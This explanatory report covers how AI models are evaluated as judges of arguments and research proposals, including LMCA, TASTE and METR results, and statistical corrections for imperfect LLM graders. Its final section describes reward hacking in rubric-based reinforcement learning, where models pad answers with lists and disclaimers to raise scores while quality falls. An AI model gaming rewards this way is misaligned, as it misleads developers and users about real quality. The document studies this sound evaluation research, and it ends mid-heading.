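LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests how well models judge arguments on questions without an agreed answer. It contains 560 positions on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, along with 1,461 critiques of those positions and 2,140 expert ratings of the critiques. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the critiques, and others rated some of them again.

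Nobody can write an answer key for whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue that people can still judge a single argument about it, especially in context. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it fails when the amounts of good at stake are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that his objection is sensible if Alice hasn't addressed it, but nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases.

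One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique finds the real flaw, which is that calling all her beliefs true, including her moral ones, is itself a moral claim. Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1:

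| Dimension | What it measures | Mistaken critique | Correct critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the point attacked | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | How well the attack succeeds | 0.00 to 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | How far the critique's claims are true | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of it is beside the point | 0.00 | 0.00 |
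| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | Holistic score | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the mistaken critique an overall score of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning.

Grading arguments still sometimes requires judgments about disputed conclusions. For example, one position holds that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position relies on the view that an act can only be bad if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Raters sometimes disagreed about how much those objections should count against the critique.

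### How LMCA scores a judge

According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is

score = 100 × correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings

The correlation used here, Pearson's, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A judge that gives every critique the same score gets no credit under this measure, but it can do well if judges are compared by average error. In an earlier version of the dataset, the average critique scored a little over 0.3, so a judge that always gave 0.3 would have had a fairly small average error. Only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than a judge that always gave the average.

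Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. By the square-root rule from the section on expert review, this implies that the ratings have a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85²).

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are logically consistent, for example whether it considers "A and B" no more probable than "A" alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The highest score one can realistically expect on the index is therefore

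0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6, plus or minus 2.1. The other two tests are worth 40 points together, so its LMCA score must have been at least about 56. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores were still well below the ceiling and loosely estimate that models will start to reach it around August 2027. Newer models have appeared since, and METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

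A judge could earn some of its score by recognising who wrote a critique, without understanding the arguments, because model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong. However, the researchers deliberately added critiques on which their best LLM judges disagreed, which makes the test harder than a random collection would be.

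### How closely the experts agree

To measure agreement, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They first worked alone, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their ratings in two meetings. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, and never just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues then measured how far each set of ratings was from the experts' final average, combining all seven dimensions into one distance:

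| Ratings | Distance from the experts' final average |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

GPT-5 was the best model tested at the time. The comparison favors the experts because their own ratings are part of the average, but they also did better in a fairer test. On 209 critiques that two experts had rated, one expert's ratings differed from the other's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from those same first ratings by 0.208.

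The experts' largest disagreements mostly came from reading a text differently or from different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion narrowed nearly all of these to within 0.3. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how compelling an intuition was. In one case, raters with opposite views on a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on its strength, which supports the decision to grade arguments rather than conclusions.

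However, only six raters took part, and four of them work together at Redwood. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

### Training a judge on the ratings

Researchers can also train a judge on expert ratings. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and trained the model to put most of its probability near the expert's rating.

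They then measured how well the model ranked critiques of the same position. If the expert gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model preferred the lower-scored one, its error was the difference, 0.7. If it ranked them correctly, its error was 0. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, averaged over five ways of dividing the data into training and test sets.

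Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. One test set had 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by humans. The untrained model gave ratings of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. The trained model rated none of the 100 that high. The untrained model may have overrated model-written critiques more often because it mistook fluent writing for good reasoning. The dataset's creators had also chosen some of those critiques because LLM judges tended to overrate them, which could also explain the difference.

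The improvement persisted on reworded critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised phrases, though it could still have relied on features that rewording doesn't change. Longer training helped further. On one split of the data, the average error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training critiques, and to 0.053 after twelve passes through a smaller set of 262.

These are large gains from little data, but Cooper is the only rater for many of the critiques in LMCA. A judge that had only learned Cooper's personal preferences would also do well on Cooper's ratings of new critiques. Testing the judge against other experts' ratings would help show whether it had learned more than those preferences. The researchers had not yet trained another model to write arguments that this judge rates highly, and they expect such a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

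### Discussing research proposals

A research proposal is even harder to grade than an argument, because its value depends on what happens if someone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

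Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within the pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers from different pairs, so persuasion within a pair could not inflate the measured agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
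|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement between researchers fell slightly after discussion. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% before discussion to 68% after it, but the 68% covers only judgments made with strong confidence. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments deserved confidence. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than ten points either way, and part of the rise could be luck.

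Baig and colleagues also used a language model to sort the recorded discussions by the cause of disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
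| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and unfamiliarity with an earlier paper account for 26% of the disagreements, and a short conversation can correct either one. It is much less likely to settle the 44% that come from different expectations or priorities.

### What the filters remove

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had given them scores at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also paired proposals written for different questions and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. The result was 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

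They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. For each proposal, they drew the score of a random researcher from the other discussion pair, then checked whether the two scores ranked the proposals in the same order as the label. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both.

The filters made the labels cleaner by removing most of the contested cases. Of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, only 65 involved strong confidence, and fewer than 20 of those also had a two-point gap. Suppose a funder has to choose between two proposals 100 times. Experts agree 80% of the time on the 20 clear choices and 50% of the time on the other 80, so their overall agreement is

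0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%

A benchmark built from the clear choices would report 80%. A model that matched the experts on it could help the funder reject obviously weak proposals, but its score would not measure how well it judges the 80 difficult choices, where the funder most needs advice. These may also include the most original ideas, since experts often disagree about whether an untried method will work.

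The filtering makes a poor score more informative, though, because at least one researcher had found each pair clear. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, and nearly all the other models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

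Some of Fable 5's errors came from rewarding the proposal that better answered the question. The rubric told graders not to focus on this, but the models tended to do it even though they saw the instruction. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs that combined proposals for different questions. If this figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

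As in GDPval, a judge could agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, which here is 77% of the time. The limit would be about 87% if experts were equally likely to disagree on every pair.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might have changed some of the labels, including ones the researchers felt sure of.

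### Evaluations designed by models

METR has tested whether models can produce this kind of work and whether they can judge it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

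The article says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design meets a minimum standard without being worth using. METR's own labels are the better guide, and they indicate clear progress from a low starting point.

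METR's staff are well placed to judge whether an evaluation design would be useful to them. They could also test the design by running it on models of known ability to see whether it ranks them correctly, and by looking for ways to pass it without the ability it is meant to measure.

Naming specific faults is more informative than giving a low grade. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Another researcher can examine those choices and decide whether METR was right to object.

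### When a model disagrees with the experts

When a model chooses a proposal that the experts rejected, its agreement score falls by the same amount whether it misjudged the proposal or identified something the experts missed.

A model's reasons sometimes show whether its judgment reflects an insight or a mistake. In the Aunt Dahlia example, Claude Opus 4 treated a report of a moral belief as a moral claim, and anyone can check that this is a mistake. It also helps to repeat the judgment with the proposals in the opposite order, because a preference that depends on order is unlikely to reflect an insight. In TASTE, reversing the order changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to do worse.

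Another test is to show the model's judgments to experts and see whether they change their minds. Before the group discussions for LMCA, Cooper rechecked most of the shared ratings while able to see the best LLM judges' verdicts. This reduced the distance between Cooper's ratings and the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper's impression was that nearly all the improvement came from looking again rather than from the verdicts. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the 2025 models' verdicts rarely contained anything important that Cooper had missed.

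A better version of this test would show experts the model's reasons in some cases and equally well-written reasons for the opposite verdict in others. If the experts changed their minds equally often in both cases, they would be responding to persuasive writing. If they moved towards the model's verdict much more often than towards the opposite one, that would be good evidence that the model's reasons identified something real in the work.

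So far, the evidence mostly supports the simpler explanation that the models are worse judges than the experts. Many of the models' errors have identifiable causes, and more capable models have generally agreed more closely with the experts on LMCA. This would be expected if the experts are responding to real differences in quality, although the models may also be getting better at predicting what experts like. The other explanation would become more plausible if stronger models began to disagree with experts consistently and the experts often accepted the models' reasons.

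Later results would be stronger evidence of a proposal's quality than more opinions. *TastyBench* tests research judgment against how quickly papers gain citations, which doesn't require new expert ratings. But citations also depend on fashion and the authors' reputations, and an incorrect paper can be cited often because its mistakes are interesting.

The most direct test would be to carry out both proposals in 20 pairs on which a model and the experts disagree, then have someone who doesn't know which proposals the model preferred judge which project in each pair achieved more. If the model's choice turned out better in at least 15 pairs, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The test would be expensive, because the human-written proposals on which TASTE's questions are based each assume four months of work by one or two researchers and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Forty projects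 of that size would take at least 160 researcher-months and up to $2.4 million in computing.

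## Correcting and reporting scores from an imperfect grader

A law firm's lawyers can usually tell whether a memo is good enough, but they have time to check only some of the memos an LLM judge has graded. If those checks show how often the judge errs, the firm can correct the judge's average score, but it still won't know which unchecked memos the judge misgraded.

### Correcting a pass rate

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good work that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and that 200 of 300 memos are good. The judge passes 180 of the good memos and 30 of the 100 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 210/300, or 70%, when the true rate is 67%. In general,

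observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders. METR's adjustment for strict maintainers is the same formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1.

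The judge was only three points off in this example because its two kinds of error nearly cancel when about 75% of the memos are good. At other true rates they don't:

| True share of good memos | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

The judge scores weak systems too high and strong ones too low. This shrinks the differences between them, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as only 6.

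### What the correction costs

The firm has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of memos that both the lawyers and the judge have graded. Suppose the set contains 100 good and 100 bad memos, and the judge alone grades another 1,000. The corrected rate is then 67%, plus or minus about 9.5 points. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates and sample sizes. The 95% intervals around the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time. For all but a few values of the true rate, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it.

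The interval is wide because dividing by 0.6 magnifies every error in the measured rates. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the divisor would be 0.1 and the formula would magnify errors tenfold. If the judge guesses at random, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

If the lawyers had graded 200 randomly chosen memos and ignored the judge, their margin of error would have been about 6.5 points. So for estimating a single pass rate, using this judge would have been worse than not using it. Lee and colleagues calculate that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for its corrected scores to do better than the same number of human grades. Even at 0.9, the judge helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, was good enough,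 but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

The formula is more useful when the firm can reuse the calibration set. The firm can then correct next month's pass rate without new grades from lawyers, even if that month's memos are much worse, as long as the judge still passes the same share of good memos and fails the same share of bad ones.

### Equally good systems that appear to differ

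That condition can fail when the firm compares two AI systems, because a judge's errors may favour one of them. Suppose 60% of each system's memos are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both systems but catches 70% of system A's bad memos and 90% of system B's.

| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Judge's pass rate | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
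| Corrected with average error rates | 66% | 54% | 11 points |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Correcting both systems' scores with the same average error rates makes the comparison worse, because it enlarges the false gap between them as if it were real.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered benchmark questions with known answers, so Fiedler could compute the true gap between them. These are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

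| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate human labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In both subjects, the margins of error for the raw and shared-rate results excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was better. In biology, the gap estimated from separate labels was in the right direction but too large.

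In biology, the judge performed much worse on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, which was a sign that a shared correction might fail. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. In maths, the difference between the two models on this measure was within its margin of error, but the shared correction still went wrong. When two systems are nearly equal, a small remaining error can make the worse one appear better. The firm should therefore have lawyers grade some memos from each system.

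### Combining a judge with a random expert sample

The last row of that table comes from a version of prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge grades everything, experts grade a random sample, and the average difference between them on the sample corrects the judge's average on the rest:

estimate = judge's average on the rest + average of (expert grade − judge grade) on the sample

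Suppose the firm has 1,000 memos, scored out of 100, and the lawyers grade a random 100 of them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge, on the other 900 memos | 70 |
| Judge, on the 100 sampled memos | 71 |
| Lawyers, on the 100 sampled memos | 66 |

The estimate is 70 + (66 − 71) = 65. The lawyers' grades alone would give 66, but the judge's scores suggest that the sample had, by chance, slightly better memos than the rest, so the method subtracts a point. The judge's tendency to score too high cancels out in the calculation.

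How far should the firm trust the judge's view that the sample was better? A weight w settles this:

estimate = experts' average + w × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

With w = 1 the estimate is 65, and with w = 0 it is the lawyers' own 66. Because the sample is random, the part in brackets averages to zero over many samples. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, however biased the judge is. In practice, software estimates the best weight from the sample, and that weight is close to zero if the judge's scores are unrelated to the lawyers'.

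Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give a simple rule for how much expert work this saves. If the judge grades far more work than the experts do,

share of expert grades saved ≈ (correlation between judge and experts)²

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of lawyers' grades needed by about 81%, but 0.5 reduces it by 25% and 0.3 by 9%, so a mediocre judge helps little. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. If there are no ties and each side wins half the time, that agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 13%.

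When the firm compares systems A and B on the same tasks, the judge's A-minus-B score differences must correlate with the lawyers'. That is, the judge must give A a bigger lead on the tasks where the lawyers do. A judge whose scores reflected only task difficulty might correlate well with the lawyers on single memos, but it would be useless for this comparison because both systems face the same tasks.

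The lawyers' sample has to be random. If they grade the memos that look interesting, the average difference may not apply to the others. The firm also can't reuse the difference for a batch of different quality. For example, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a sample in which half the memos are good, so the difference is −10 points. If only 20% of the next batch is good, the judge passes 42%, and the old difference gives an estimate of 32%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give the correct 20%.

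Both methods correct the judge towards the experts. If the lawyers all overrate polished memos, so will the corrected score.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

A firm may want to know whether a language model can replace its human graders for a task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human graders and 50 to 100 graded items. For each person in turn, the test compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people.

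Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each mark 100 memos as pass or fail. To compare the judge with Anna, the firm checks which of them agrees with more of the other two lawyers on each memo. Say the judge does better on 10 memos, Anna does better on 12, and they tie on 78. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as Anna on 88% of memos, and Anna is at least as good as the judge on 90%.

The test also has an allowance for cost, because a judge is much cheaper than a lawyer. The hypothesis to reject is

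judge's share ≤ person's share − allowance

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which tested a judge against three graduate students, used the allowance of 0.15 that Calderon and colleagues suggest for skilled annotators. With that allowance, the 88% for the firm's judge has to exceed 75%, and a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis with a p-value of about 0.003. The firm then repeats the test for Ben and Carla, correcting for the greater chance of a lucky win across three tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the lawyers.

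Without the allowance, the judge would have lost to Anna. A judge that passes may therefore be slightly worse than a person but worth the price. The firm should set the allowance before it sees the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the ten. This way of counting is generous because a single passing combination is enough. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a later study of student answers in economics and medicine, at least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 rubric criteria, but only 41.87% of all the combinations passed. A firm that tries many combinations and keeps the best should test it again on new memos, because it may have come out best by chance.

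The test also needs each person to grade a fair number of items. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts, far too few to test the judge against any one person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by testing the judge against a typical member of the group. Its software repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. By default, disagreement, which is one minus alpha, may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the judge must be reliably above 0.56.

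Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) when each judge used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on four other datasets. On one of those four, agreement among people was 0.90, and adding the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

One dataset of images had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test's results. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, though images of everyday objects are very different from legal memos.

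The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2. By that standard, the firm shouldn't use it on a criterion that its own lawyers can't apply consistently.

### When several ratings are defensible

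All these methods usually treat one label per item as correct. Suppose the criterion is "gives a recommendation", and 30 of 100 memos tell the client to "consider settling", so both "met" and "unmet" are defensible for those 30. The lawyers have to pick one label and choose "met". Judge X also treats both labels as defensible but picks "unmet". Judge Y always picks "met" for these memos but makes real errors on the others.

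| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 70 clear memos | 70 | 60 |
| Same label as the lawyers on the 30 debatable memos | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement with the lawyers' labels | 70% | 90% |
| Defensible verdicts | 100% | 90% |

The usual agreement rate selects judge Y, which makes ten real errors, over judge X, which makes none.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of the work on toxic comments described in the first section. It tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by comparing all the ratings that people and models found reasonable.

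These figures depend on an assumption about how often people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for this rate. When it was below about 20% to 30%, the best conventional measure selected judges nearly as well as the researchers' own measure. That conventional measure compares the distribution of people's labels with the distribution of the judge's, instead of comparing majority labels.

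If 65% of lawyers choose "met", 65% may think only "met" is right, or 50% may think so while another 30% accept both answers and split evenly between them. Both cases produce the same data, so collecting more forced choices cannot distinguish them. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking graders to mark every reasonable answer. If the firm already has forced choices, it can ask graders for both kinds of answer on a small subset of items. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

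The firm can then decide what to do with debatable memos. It might count "consider settling" as a recommendation when it compares two AI systems, but send such a memo back for revision before a client sees it.

### Screening judges without human labels

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that a firm could use to narrow down candidate judges before any lawyer has graded a memo. They tried it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, gave feedback on 200 scenarios, and five judges scored the feedback on seven measures.

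The researchers first defined the measures and looked for missing, duplicate or constant scores. They then compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, tested whether any judge favoured its own model family, and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. They have not yet done the last step, which is to compare the judges with experts.

The screening found that some of Qwen3-8B's answers had been cut off, which lowered its scores, and that one commercial judge reported invented facts no other judge noticed. On six of the seven measures, two local judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. No judge met the criterion for family bias. Granite led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but its lead was not clear enough to meet the researchers' rule for choosing it.

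Their rule keeps a local judge if the data show no clear difference from the commercial ones. Testing on fewer scenarios would widen the margins of error, so more judges would pass. Requiring evidence that any difference is small would be safer.

Disagreement between two judges puts a lower limit on their average error rate. If they give different yes/no verdicts on 30% of criteria, and each criterion has a right answer, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement proves much less because, as DeShong and colleagues acknowledge, judges can share a bias. The judges that repeated 96% of Jev's confident errors would have looked excellent in a screening based on agreement.

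### What to report

A reader can't apply any of these corrections to a bare score such as "70%". Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judges' results, and the other studies suggest several additions:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full rubric, weights and scoring rules | The same verdicts can produce different scores |
| Judge's exact version, prompt and settings | Error rates change with the model and the wording |
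| Number and qualifications of human graders, and items per grader | One lawyer's habits may decide the result |
| Agreement between people, and between people and the judge | Readers need both to interpret either |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each system | Unequal error rates can create a false gap |
| Correction used, and how the firm chose the calibration set | A shared or non-random set can bias the result |
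| Margin of error, and the sources of error it covers | Many intervals cover only the choice of tasks |
| Treatment of ties, missing verdicts and debatable cases | These choices can change a win rate by many points |

Treating every verdict as independent can understate the margin of error, because a weak memo tends to fail many criteria at once. Suppose a judge applies 30 criteria to each of 40 memos and finds 70% of them met. If the 1,200 verdicts were independent, the margin would be 2.6 points. But the sample is the 40 memos, and if their scores typically vary by 15 points, the margin is nearly 5 points.

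That margin covers only the choice of tasks. The graders add their own uncertainty, since a judge may score the same memo differently on another run, and a different calibration set would have given different error rates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents the variation between runs. Fiedler uses a bootstrap to include uncertainty from both the tasks and the graders. A program draws new sets of tasks and new calibration sets at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the corrected score each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If two systems did the same tasks, each draw has to keep their outputs for each task together.

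Suppose A beats B on 40 tasks, loses on 30 and ties on 30. A's win rate is 57% if the firm drops the ties, 55% if it counts each tie as half a win, and 40% if it keeps the ties in the total but doesn't count them as wins. All three methods are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "40%" would think A had lost.

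## What happens when models are trained to score well on rubrics

Correcting a judge's scores works only while its error rates stay the same, and training can change those rates. A model trained on a rubric score learns to write whatever raises the score, including text the judge wrongly passes and text the rubric was never meant to reward.

### From a rubric to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with the highest rewards. This works well for maths and code, where a program can check the result. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to extend this method to open-ended questions in medicine and science.

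Their model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a program computed the weighted share met. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. An algorithm called GRPO then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

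If four memos earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the last memo and less likely to produce the first. The rubric is not part of the model's input. A criterion that every answer in the group meets has no effect on training, because advantages depend only on score differences within the group.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 questions in each field. Language models wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria per question, from reference answers. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on ratings given without a rubric, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both are relative increases. A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations compared several rewards:

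| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases as a grader. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

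### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Suppose the law firm's rubric gives 3 of its 10 points for "mentions the risks of suing". If the writers have never seen the rubric, mentioning the risks is a fair sign of a good memo, because a lawyer who mentions them has usually thought about them.

Suppose a developer now trains a model on the rubric. Some of its memos analyse one serious risk, that a court may strike down the clause and so free the managers of the other bakeries too. Other memos list twelve risks in a line each, from legal fees to bad publicity. The long list is more likely to include what the judge model is checking for. But it takes up space, so fewer of those memos properly explain whether the court may narrow the clause.

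| Chance of meeting the criterion | One risk analysed | Twelve risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Explains whether the court may narrow the clause (5 points) | 30% | 20% |
| Mentions the risks of suing (3 points) | 60% | 95% |
| Recommends a next step (2 points) | 90% | 90% |
| Average score | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Legal memos with lists score higher on average, so training makes lists more common even though the memos are getting worse. The model could have raised its score as much by explaining the law better, but adding a list is easier. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

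Real rubrics encourage reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 criteria from a large collection of medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way an answer might be misleading or bloated.

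After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which is close to the bakery example. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

A developer can look for such incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore score higher after dropping the key advice and adding a medical term.

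### Where the score and the quality part

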